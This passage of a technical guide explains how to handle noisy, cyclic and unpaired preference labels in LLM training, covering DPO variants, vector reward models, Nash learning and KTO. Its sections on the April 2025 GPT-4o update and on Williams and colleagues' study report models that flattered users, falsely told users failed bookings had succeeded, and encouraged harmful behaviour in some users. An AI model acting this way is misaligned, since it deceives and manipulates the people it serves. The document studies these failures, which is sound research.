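The table shows scores on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers. GRPO and GSPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that reward each answer relative to the others in its group.

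| Reward used in training | Qwen3-14B with GRPO | Qwen3-8B with GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Share of comparisons won, no cleaning | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| Elo ratings, as in chess | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Wins minus losses after removing cycles | 52.7 | 52.3 |

Cleaning added 1.3 points in one case and 0.5 in the other. In a separate test of the cleaning rule, removing the smallest set of labels scored 52.7, compared with 51.6 for breaking cycles at random, 51.2 for no cleaning, and 51.0 for reversing the labels instead of removing them.

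Each of these figures is the highest score reached at any point in two training runs, which favors lucky fluctuations, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error. Still, cleaning beat the uncleaned win rate with all four wordings of the instructions and all three judges they tried, so a small gain is plausible. The exception was the WritingBench benchmark, where the 8B model did slightly better without cleaning.

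Both methods need several answers per prompt and labels on most of the pairs, so they don't help with the common type of dataset that has one pair per prompt.

### Building the noise rate into the loss

Wrong labels are a problem even with one pair per prompt, but a developer can allow for them in training without identifying them. DPO's loss for a pair is −log p, where p is the probability of the recorded label under the model's implied rewards. The loss keeps falling as p approaches 100%, so training pushes the model towards certainty on every pair, including mislabelled ones.

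Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, proposed a simple change in a 2023 note. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the loss can count each label as correct with weight 1 − ε and as wrong with weight ε:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log p \; - \; \varepsilon \log(1-p)$$

This is conservative DPO, which applies label smoothing, an older technique for training classifiers. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − ε)/p = ε/(1 − p), so p = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 80%, which corresponds to a scaled gap in implied reward of 1.39. Widening the gap further raises the loss.

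Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for the noise instead of limiting the model's confidence. They look for a loss whose average over the random flips equals the loss on clean labels. Let L be that corrected loss when the recorded label favours an answer, and L′ the corrected loss when it favours the other one. If the answer really is better, its label is right with probability 1 − ε, so the corrected loss has to satisfy

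$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L + \varepsilon\,L' = -\log p$$

If the other answer is better, the same reasoning gives (1 − ε)L′ + εL = −log(1 − p). Solving the two equations gives the loss for robust DPO:

$$L = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log p + \varepsilon \log(1-p)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Robust DPO uses the same two terms as conservative DPO, but it subtracts the second instead of adding it, then scales up the result. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2) and the model assigns an 80% probability to the truly better answer being preferred. The clean loss would be −log 0.8 = 0.22. The corrected loss is −0.24 for a correct label and 2.07 for a flipped one. Weighted by 80% and 20%, these average 0.22, the same as the clean loss.

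The losses also differ in how hard each pair pushes the model towards its recorded label. For ordinary DPO the strength of the push is 1 − p. For conservative DPO it is (1 − ε) − p, and for robust DPO it is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) − p. With ε = 0.2 the three are:

| Probability the model gives the recorded label | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
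| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

Suppose 20% of the labels on many similar pairs are flipped at random, and the model has to treat all the pairs alike. With ordinary DPO, the effects of right and wrong labels balance when the model gives the truly better answer a probability of 80%, so random noise already makes it less confident. With conservative DPO the probability is 68%, because the loss allows for noise on top of the noise already in the data. With robust DPO it is 100%, the same as training on clean labels.

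The methods behave differently if the model is large enough to memorise individual pairs. Ordinary DPO then drives the predicted probability of every label towards 100%, whether the label is right or wrong, and conservative DPO stops at 80%. Robust DPO is the most vulnerable to overfitting, because the gradient on each pair's margin never falls below 0.33 in size and the loss has no lower limit. A developer who uses it should keep training short and monitor performance on held-out pairs.

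Both corrections need a value for ε, but the agreement rates discussed earlier give only a range, which was 16% to 27% for InstructGPT's training labels. If the true rate is 27% and the developer sets 16%, robust DPO settles at about 84% for the better answer, which is more confident than ordinary DPO's 73%. If the true rate is 16% and the developer sets 27%, the pushes never balance and the gap keeps growing. The lower end of the range is therefore the safer setting.

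Both corrections also assume that the flips are independent of the answers. The biased judge described earlier has an overall noise rate of 20% but a 60% error rate on pairs where the shorter answer is better. On those pairs, ordinary DPO would learn to favour the longer answer with 60% confidence. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 would raise that to 67%, because it treats the majority label as right and corrects towards it.

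Chowdhury and colleagues report that robust DPO withstood label noise better than ordinary DPO, both in generating film reviews with positive sentiment and in training on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. Robust DPO corrects for random errors but, like ordinary DPO, can't represent a preference cycle.

### Giving each answer a vector

A reward model can represent cycles if it gives each answer more than one number. In the General Preference Model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, each answer has a vector. The smallest version has two numbers per answer, (a, b), and the score of answer i against answer j is

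$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j, \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(s(i \succ j)\big)$$

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. The chance that i beats j and the chance that j beats i therefore add up to one, and an answer scores zero against itself. If b is 1 for every answer, the score is a_i − a_j and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

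Now place three answers at equal distances around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

| Answer | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.866 |

The score of A against B is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. The score of B against C is (−0.5)(−0.866) − (0.866)(−0.5) = 0.866, and the score of C against A is the same. Since σ(0.866) is about 0.70, each answer beats the next about 70% of the time. This is the 70 to 30 cycle that no set of single scores can reproduce.

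For vectors of length one, the score is the sine of the angle from the first answer to the second, so it can't exceed 1 and the model could never predict a preference above 73%. The training loss therefore divides the score by 0.1. The three vectors above then predict 99.98% for each comparison, and the model has to learn a smaller weight for the prompt to get back to 70%. The full model uses several pairs of numbers per answer, each with its own weight for the prompt, and adds up their scores. With enough pairs, it can match any pattern of preferences among a given set of answers.

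The General Preference Model also takes little compute to run, because it processes each answer only once, as an ordinary reward model does. A model that processes two answers together can represent cycles too, but ranking eight answers by comparing every pair takes 28 passes, or 56 to check both orders.

### How it performed

The direct test used four sets of cyclic preferences with 216 to 363 items each. The researchers built them from triples of responses in UltraFeedback where, for example, A rated higher than B on honesty, B rated higher than C on helpfulness, and C rated higher than A on honesty. They trained a General Preference Model and a Bradley-Terry model, both based on Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. The General Preference Model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in all four sets, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%.

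Any ranking gets at least one comparison wrong in every three-way cycle, so no single-score model can exceed 66.7% accuracy here. The Bradley-Terry model came close to that limit on three of the four sets, although the paper describes it as behaving like random guessing.

The researchers made these cycles by switching criteria, so the test shows that the new model can learn cycles, but not that developers will encounter them. The paper also gives two examples from UltraFeedback meant to show cycles without a change of criterion, but two examples don't show how common such cycles are.

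On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the General Preference Model scored 82.29% against 74.85% for the Bradley-Terry model when both used Gemma 2B, and 91.90% against 90.56% when both used Llama 3.1 8B. The General Preference Model's scores are for the best of four vector sizes, though every size beat the Bradley-Terry model. Cycles can't explain the gain, because each RewardBench item is a single pair of answers, and one number per answer can rank any single pair correctly. The extra numbers probably helped the model fit the training data in other ways.

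The researchers then used both kinds of reward model to train Llama 3 8B in three rounds and measured its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval. With 8B reward models and the researchers' own training method, the final win rate was 41.54% with the General Preference Model and 38.56% with the Bradley-Terry model. But the General Preference Model led to answers that were 65% longer, and when the benchmark corrected for length, its win rate was lower, at 38.98% against 40.37%. Its final score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was also lower, at 7.54 against 8.26. The paper suggests that the vectors better capture the value of thorough answers, but a stronger preference for length would produce the same results.

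A model that can represent any cycle can also learn cycles that come from annotator error, which a single-score model has to average away. It makes sense to check that cycles persist after relabelling before switching to the more flexible model.

### What to train towards when preferences form a cycle

When preferences are cyclic there may be no best answer to train towards, so developers need another goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Munos and colleagues, borrows one from game theory. Two models each write an answer to the same prompt, and the one whose answer annotators prefer wins. The goal is a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time:

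$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

A model that meets this goal is a Nash equilibrium of the game. If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium model always writes that answer. In the even 70 to 30 cycle, it writes each of the three answers a third of the time. Munos and colleagues also penalize drifting from the reference model, so their solution is a compromise between this goal and staying close to the reference model.

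The methods differ more when the cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. The table shows how often each answer would appear under several methods if the reference model gave all three the same probability. The last column shows the win rate of the strongest single answer against each method's mixture.

| Method | A | B | C | Best answer's win rate against the mixture |
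|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model, β = 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 55% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model, β close to 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Simple Markov chain | 25% | 39% | 36% | 55% |
| Nash equilibrium, no penalty for drift | 33% | 50% | 17% | 50% |

The Bradley-Terry model gives B and C equal scores because they win equally often on average. In the equilibrium, C is much less common than B because it loses to B, the most common answer. The gain is modest even in this strongly cyclic case, where always writing B would beat the β = 1 mixture only 55% of the time.

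Work from 2026 takes the idea in two directions. In the first, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* separates the part of the preferences that a ranking can explain from the part that is cyclic. In the example, the log-odds of the three preferences are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. Without a cycle they would add up to zero around the loop, but they add up to 2.64. Subtracting a third of that, 0.88, from each leaves values that fit one score per answer, 0 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.51 for C. The subtracted part is an even cycle in which each answer beats the next 71% of the time. Ordinary reward-based training can then use the ranking part, and the size of the cyclic part indicates how much a single score leaves out.

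The other approach uses a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states. In its simplest form, the chain starts at any answer, picks another at random, and moves there with the probability that annotators prefer it. The share of time the chain spends at each answer becomes that answer's target probability in training. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, these targets match the probabilities from the reward model at β = 1 with a reference model that gives every answer equal probability. In the table, they stay close to the Bradley-Terry solution even with a strong cycle.

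Game-based training is also difficult in practice because a model that learns by beating its current self tends to circle when preferences are cyclic. It shifts towards the answer that beats the one it currently favours, then towards the answer that beats that one. The convergence proof in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* covers the average of all the models produced during training, but a developer normally releases the last one. The drift penalty in Nash learning helps because it pulls the model towards a fixed point.

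### Whether a single score is good enough

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary reward models handle cycles better than the theory suggests. Earlier work showed that a reward model can fail to give its highest score to a Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other in majority comparison. Xiao and colleagues prove that this can't happen if annotators compare every pair of answers to a prompt and each pair gets exactly one label. The result holds even if the labels contain cycles and different people label different pairs.

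The reason is fairly simple. With one label per pair, every comparison that involves the winner favours it, so raising its score always lowers the loss. More generally, when each pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\sum_{j \neq k} \sigma(r_k - r_j) = \text{share of comparisons } k \text{ won, summed over its opponents}$$

for every answer k. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. If D beats A, B and C, and those three form a cycle, D has three wins and the others have one each. The reward model puts D first and ties the rest. A cycle among the losing answers does no harm to the choice of the best one.

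Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice, but the result depends on several conditions:

- **Every pair has a label.** Most public datasets have two answers per prompt, so the condition holds but there is nothing to prove. Xiao and colleagues rely on OpenAI's account of annotators who each ranked four to nine answers. But a ranking can't contain a cycle, so the theorem adds little there either.
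- **Each answer has its own free score.** A real reward model is a network that shares its parameters across all prompts, and it can't always set each score independently. Xiao and colleagues cite work showing that reward functions linear in their parameters can fail to recover the majority ranking.
- **A winner exists.** If no answer beats all the others, the reward model has no winner to find. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility*, discussed earlier, found that winners become rarer as the number of answers grows if annotators have little shared sense of quality.

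The most important limit is that, with one label per pair, the "winner" is the answer that won each of its comparisons in the dataset, which may not be the answer that most people prefer. Suppose 51% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, 48% rank them Y, Z, X, and 1% rank them Z, Y, X. X is the Condorcet winner, because 51% prefer it to each of the others. But if a randomly chosen person labels each pair, X wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time. Y wins both of its own 49% of the time, mostly because almost everyone prefers it to Z. The reward model is then more likely to rank Y first than X, and the theorem still holds, because Y is the winner in the developer's labels.

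Collecting more labels doesn't help an ordinary reward model here. With many labels per pair, it ranks answers by their average win rate (the Borda count). Y's rates of 49% and 99% average 74%, while X wins 51% against each opponent, so Y comes first. Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing the labels on each pair with a single majority label before training. The reward model then ranks answers by the number of opponents they beat (the Copeland rule), and X comes first. The researchers acknowledge that this needs many more annotators and that with one label per pair it is identical to standard training.

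X may not be the right answer to prefer, since 49% of people rank it last and nobody ranks Y last. For this kind of disagreement, Xiao and colleagues propose instead that the model write each answer about as often as people rank it first. In this example, it would write X 51% of the time, Y 48% and Z 1%. Standard reward modelling doesn't generally achieve this, so they suggest approximating it by reweighting the pairwise loss by the share of annotators who rank each answer first. This again requires several people to judge all the answers to the same prompt.

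## Collecting unpaired feedback

All the repairs above start from labelled pairs. Many products already store something simpler, a single answer with some sign of how it was received. Developers can use these records to label answers desirable or undesirable, but what the labels mean depends on the source.

| Source | Who gives the label | Desirable means | Undesirable means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and emoji reactions | A user, during the conversation | The user liked the answer enough to press a button | The user disliked it enough to press a button or, in some datasets, pressed nothing |
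| Clicks and other behaviour | A user who isn't trying to give feedback | The user clicked | The user did nothing |
| Follow-up messages | A user, though a model usually interprets the message | The user praised the answer | The user corrected it, rephrased the request or asked for clarification |
| Accept or reject decisions | An expert or reviewer | The answer met the reviewer's standard | It did not |
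| Automatic checks | A program | The answer passed the check | It failed |
| Ratings cut at a threshold | An annotator rates, and the developer picks the threshold | The rating is above the threshold | The rating is below it |
| Split pairs | An annotator who compared two answers | The answer beat one other answer | The answer lost to one other answer |

### Reactions from users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from its Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The researchers labelled messages with a heart 1 and all others 0, so the messages labelled 0 include every answer that people liked but did not react to.

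A random sample of a million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their training set of a million. A reward model trained on this set therefore overestimates the chance of a heart in real traffic. The odds of a heart are 1 to 999 in real traffic and 1 to 9 in the training set, about 111 times higher. If the model predicts a 50% chance of a heart for an answer, the chance in real traffic is about 0.9%.

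Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts correlated with whether people came back. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations between users, so they don't show that better-liked answers bring people back.

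Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. The reward model learned these patterns. It also penalised some appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to correct for this.

The researchers then trained a Llama 3 70B model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested three versions on real users. A small weight on hearts raised the heart rate by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. With a weight three times as large, the heart rate rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In the training data, messages with "bye" were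 twice as likely as average to get a heart.

Testing also takes many prompts because labels are rare. Each version answered at least a million prompts, but the baseline received only about 1,000 hearts. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%.

### Feedback in follow-up messages

People often react in their next message instead of pressing a rating button. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled just over 100 conversations by hand and found feedback, mostly negative, in more than half of the later user messages. The true rate is probably lower, since about two thirds of the conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had labelled feedback.

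Labelling by hand doesn't scale, so they also had GPT-4o-mini detect the feedback. Only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found 36% of the actual feedback. Praise was a poor guide to quality. Prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and in the LMSYS data, from a site where people compare chatbots, they were of lower quality. Many came from people who were trying to get a model to break its rules and praised it when it complied.

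Liu and colleagues then used KTO to train two 7-billion-parameter models on this feedback, labeling answers that drew praise as desirable and those that drew complaints as undesirable. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random prompts from the same sources. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
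|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on LMSYS feedback | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| KTO on WildChat feedback | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fine-tuning, LMSYS prompts | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning, WildChat prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |

KTO had little effect on Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. It helped Mistral, which started from a much lower score, but mainly when the feedback came from WildChat, a log of people using GPT models for everyday tasks. The comparison with fine-tuning doesn't isolate the quality of the labels, because KTO learned from the original answers, many of them from older and weaker models, while fine-tuning used new answers from a stronger one.

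A fairer test is whether complaints help identify the prompts a model needs to improve on. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints, then compared fine-tuning on those answers with fine-tuning on answers to random prompts. The models trained on random prompts did better in all four WildBench comparisons, though two of the gaps were tiny, and the MT-Bench results were evenly split.

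Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to use. They had models revise answers that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. An LLM judge often missed the improvement. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

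The judge's verdicts on whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human checks on the real conversations (kappa 0.24), so these percentages are rough. The benefit also came from the text of the complaint, which a binary label discards. Developers who collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or follow-up messages should therefore store the user's words along with the label.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it decided that 47.9% should. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the first recipe was not a bad answer for other people. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the decisions in a sample. Without such a filter, roughly half of the undesirable labels would train a model to apply one person's requirements to everyone.

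### Expert decisions and automatic checks

An accept or reject decision usually comes from someone whose job is to apply a standard, such as an editor who approves drafted replies to customers. If the standard is written down, other people can check the labels against it. When an editor changes two words before approving a reply, the approved text is no longer exactly what the model wrote, so the developer should keep both versions and label the original draft by how much the editor had to change. The reason for a rejection also matters, since a reviewer may reject a draft only because the customer has already cancelled the order.

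Automatic checks are cheap and consistent, but a wrong answer can still pass. The share of passing answers that are wrong depends partly on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones. If the model writes a correct program 80% of the time, 82 of every 100 programs pass and 2 of those are wrong, so 2.4% of the desirable labels are mistakes. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, 37 pass and 7 of those are wrong, or 19%. The same tests therefore produce noisier desirable labels on harder tasks. The mistakes are also systematic, because a flaw the tests don't cover will pass every time and training will reinforce it.

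### Splitting pairs into single labels

As the Canberra example showed, splitting a pair can label a good answer undesirable. It can also label a bad one desirable. Suppose an annotator rates two answers to each of two prompts, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Prompt | Answer | Rating | Label from splitting the pair | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | desirable | desirable | desirable | desirable |
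| 1 | B | 8 | undesirable | desirable | desirable | undesirable |
| 2 | C | 4 | desirable | desirable | undesirable | undesirable |
| 2 | D | 2 | undesirable | undesirable | undesirable | undesirable |

Splitting the pairs marks B undesirable and C desirable, although B's rating is twice as high as C's. Ethayarajh and colleagues called this conversion naive, expected a more careful one to work better, and left it to future work. In some experiments they kept only one answer from each pair, but its label still depended on whether it had won a comparison.

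The size of the error depends on how often the model's answers are good. Suppose a share g of all answers are good, the two answers in a pair are independent of each other, and the annotator always picks the better one. If one answer is good and the other bad, both split labels are right. If both are good or both are bad, one of the two labels is wrong. The share of wrong labels is then

$$\frac{g^2 + (1-g)^2}{2}$$

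When each preference pair is split into one desirable and one undesirable label, the share of wrong labels is 25% if half of the answers are good, 34% if 80% are good, and 41% if 90% are good, even with a perfect annotator. When 90% of the answers are good, 81% of the undesirable labels are on good answers, but only 1% of the desirable labels are on bad ones. Splitting pairs therefore works worse for a model that already answers well.

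When annotators compare every pair among several answers to a prompt, each answer gets one label per comparison, and the share of its labels that are desirable equals its win rate. The win rate is more informative than a single label, but it still measures an answer only against the others in its group.

### Cutting ratings at a threshold

Ratings avoid this problem because each answer gets its own score. With a threshold of 5, B is desirable and C is undesirable. Lowering the threshold to 3 makes C desirable, and raising it to 8.5 makes B undesirable. A sensible threshold is the lowest rating at which the developer would be happy for a user to receive the answer.

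Labels are least reliable near the threshold. If ratings vary around an answer's true quality with a standard deviation of one point, an answer whose true quality is 5.5 will fall below a threshold of 5 about 31% of the time, compared with about 2% for an answer at 7. A developer can discard ratings close to the threshold or, as Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, give more weight to ratings far from it. If some raters are stricter than others, standardizing each person's ratings first helps, as in the translation study described earlier.

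The threshold also determines how many answers get each label. In the table, three of the four answers are desirable at a threshold of 3, and one is at 8.5. Choosing a threshold to make the numbers equal changes what the labels mean. Training can handle the imbalance instead, since KTO has a setting that balances the influence of the two labels.

### Who responds and who stays silent

Balancing the labels doesn't correct for differences between the people who respond and those who don't. Suppose 10,000 people each receive an answer and 80% are satisfied. Satisfied people press thumbs-up 0.5% of the time, and dissatisfied people press thumbs-down 4% of the time. The developer gets 40 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, so two thirds of the labels are negative even though 80% of the people were satisfied. Collecting labels from ten times as many users wouldn't change these proportions.

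If the developer knew the two response rates, they could count each thumbs-up as 200 users and each thumbs-down as 25, which recovers the 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied users. To estimate the rates, the developer could ask a random sample of users directly and compare their answers with the clicks. This interrupts people, and some will still not reply, but the sample can be small.

Treating silence as undesirable is riskier. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* when they trained a model on one person's writing as desirable and other people's writing as undesirable. Much of the other writing was good, and penalising it pushed the model away from skills that everyone needs. They corrected for this with a method from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on known positives and an unlabelled mix of positives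 and negatives.

To apply the method to ignored answers, the developer first assumes that a share α of them were desirable. The developer then calculates the average loss for the ignored answers and for the known desirable answers, as if all of them were undesirable, subtracts α times the second loss from the first, and divides by 1 − α. If α is 0.3 and the losses are 0.9 and 1.6, the corrected loss is (0.9 − 0.48)/0.7 = 0.6. This works only if the known desirable answers resemble the desirable ones that people ignored. That condition would not hold if the known desirable answers were those that received hearts in companionship chats and the dataset also contained questions about tax.

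### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

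OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to 29 April. On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

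OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that separated the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The post is therefore good evidence that the company suspected the thumbs data of contributing to the sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed.

The reasons testing missed the problem are clearer. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because a small trial with users had gone well. Such trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, among other things. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up would tend to do well on that measure, so the trial was a weak check on the new reward.

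Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. It promised to revise how it collects feedback and to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not say it would stop using thumbs data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

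Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed ticket bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and reacted badly when told about it. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded encouragement. This happened even when only 2% of users were like this, and the model still treated the others properly.

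The researchers designed the simulated users to be gullible or easily pleased, so the study doesn't measure how many real people would respond this way. It does show that ordinary testing can miss manipulation. A problem that affects 2% of users barely changes average satisfaction, and the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

### Clicks and non-clicks in ToolRec

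Clicks are far more plentiful than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but a missing click is hard to interpret. *ToolRec* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-14B to suggest follow-up requests in Xiaobu, an assistant on OPPO phones with over 150 million monthly users. The model writes several suggestions at once. If the user clicks any of them, the whole set is labeled desirable, including the suggestions the user ignored; otherwise the set is labeled undesirable.

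Someone who rarely clicks on anything will ignore good suggestions too, so Luo and colleagues weight each example before training with KTO. One weight depends on the user's usual click rate and ranges from 0.75 to 1.25. It gives more importance to clicks from people who rarely click and to missing clicks from people who click often. The dividing line is a click rate of 7%, and three quarters of users fall below it.

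The other weight favours suggestions that operate the phone, such as clearing its storage. A clicked suggestion of this kind gets a weight between 1 and 2.25, depending on how often people use the function. The scale rises steeply, so a function at the middle of the ranking gets only 1.11. If nobody clicks the suggestion, its weight is zero, so training ignores it. All other suggestions get a weight of 1. The method uses the larger of the two weights for a click and the smaller for a missing click.

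| What happened | Weight from the user's click rate | Weight from the suggestion | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare clicker clicks an ordinary suggestion | 1.19 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Frequent clicker clicks an ordinary suggestion | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequent clicker clicks the most-used phone function | 0.81 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Rare clicker ignores an ordinary suggestion | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Frequent clicker ignores an ordinary suggestion | 1.19 | 1 | 1 |
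| Anyone ignores a phone function | 0.81 or 1.19 | 0 | 0 |

In this table, a rare clicker is one unit below the dividing line on the method's scale and a frequent clicker is one unit above it. The combination rule cancels half of the user weighting. Luo and colleagues argue that a missing click from a frequent clicker is strong evidence of a bad suggestion, but the rule always uses the smaller weight, so that missing click never counts for more than 1. The zero weight reflects the company's wish for more suggestions that operate the phone, rather than confidence, and it means the model never learns from users who don't want them.

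From 21 to 27 April 2026, the team gave each of four models 5% of the traffic:

| Model | Clicks | Click rate | Suggestions relevant to the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,063,499 | 30.95% | 97.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,069,529 | 30.98% | 95.9% |
| KTO without weights | 1,100,807 | 31.67% | 95.6% |
| ToolRec | 1,113,871 | 31.98% | 95.7% |

ToolRec got 4.7% more clicks than the starting model, but KTO without weights accounted for about three quarters of that gain, and the weights added 1.2%. In a second test the following week, with 2% of traffic per model, ToolRec got 8.2% more clicks than unweighted KTO. The size of the weights' benefit is uncertain because the two results differ so much and Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Relevance fell slightly for all three trained models, though an LLM judge rated only 1,000 suggestions per model.

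Most of the gain came from people who already clicked a lot. ToolRec got 8.9% more clicks than the starting model among frequent clickers, but only 0.5% more among people who rarely clicked. Among those who rarely clicked, unweighted KTO got 2.9% fewer clicks than the starting model. If the overall click rate and the 7% dividing line use the same definition, the most active quarter of users must supply at least 83% of all clicks. A model trained on raw clicks therefore learns mainly what those users want.

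### Checks before training

These checks cost little next to a training run, and most need only a spreadsheet and a few days of annotators' time.

1. Record where each label came from, and keep a thumbs-down separate from silence. Once both become "undesirable" in one column, nobody can separate them again.
2. Have careful annotators relabel about 200 desirable and 200 undesirable answers against a written standard, without seeing the original labels. Calculate the error rate for each label separately, because an average can hide a problem like the one with split pairs, where nearly all the errors are on one side.
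3. Compare the labelled answers with a random sample of all traffic, by topic, language and length. If companionship chats supply 40% of the labels but 5% of the traffic, reduce their weight or collect more labels elsewhere.
4. Count the labels per user and cap the number that any one person can contribute. When setting aside test data, keep all of a person's labels together, or the test will partly measure how well the model remembers individuals.
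5. Try to predict the labels from surface features alone, such as length, refusals, compliments and farewells. If this works almost as well as a classifier that reads the whole answer, the model can learn to please the labels without improving its answers.
6. Separate complaints that apply to everyone from personal requests, and check a sample of these decisions by hand.
7. Choose a measure of success that doesn't come from the same button. For thumbs data, this could be expert ratings of accuracy and a test for sycophancy, with results for vulnerable groups reported separately from the average.

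## Training on unpaired feedback with KTO

KTO measures each labelled answer against a reference point instead of a second answer. The idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between risky options.

### Prospect theory

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the example of a gamble that wins $100 with 80% probability and loses $100 with 20% probability. It pays $60 on average, but most people would give it up for much less. Prospect theory explains this by assuming that people judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss from a reference point z₀, such as the money they have now. If x = z − z₀ is the gain or loss, its typical value to a person is

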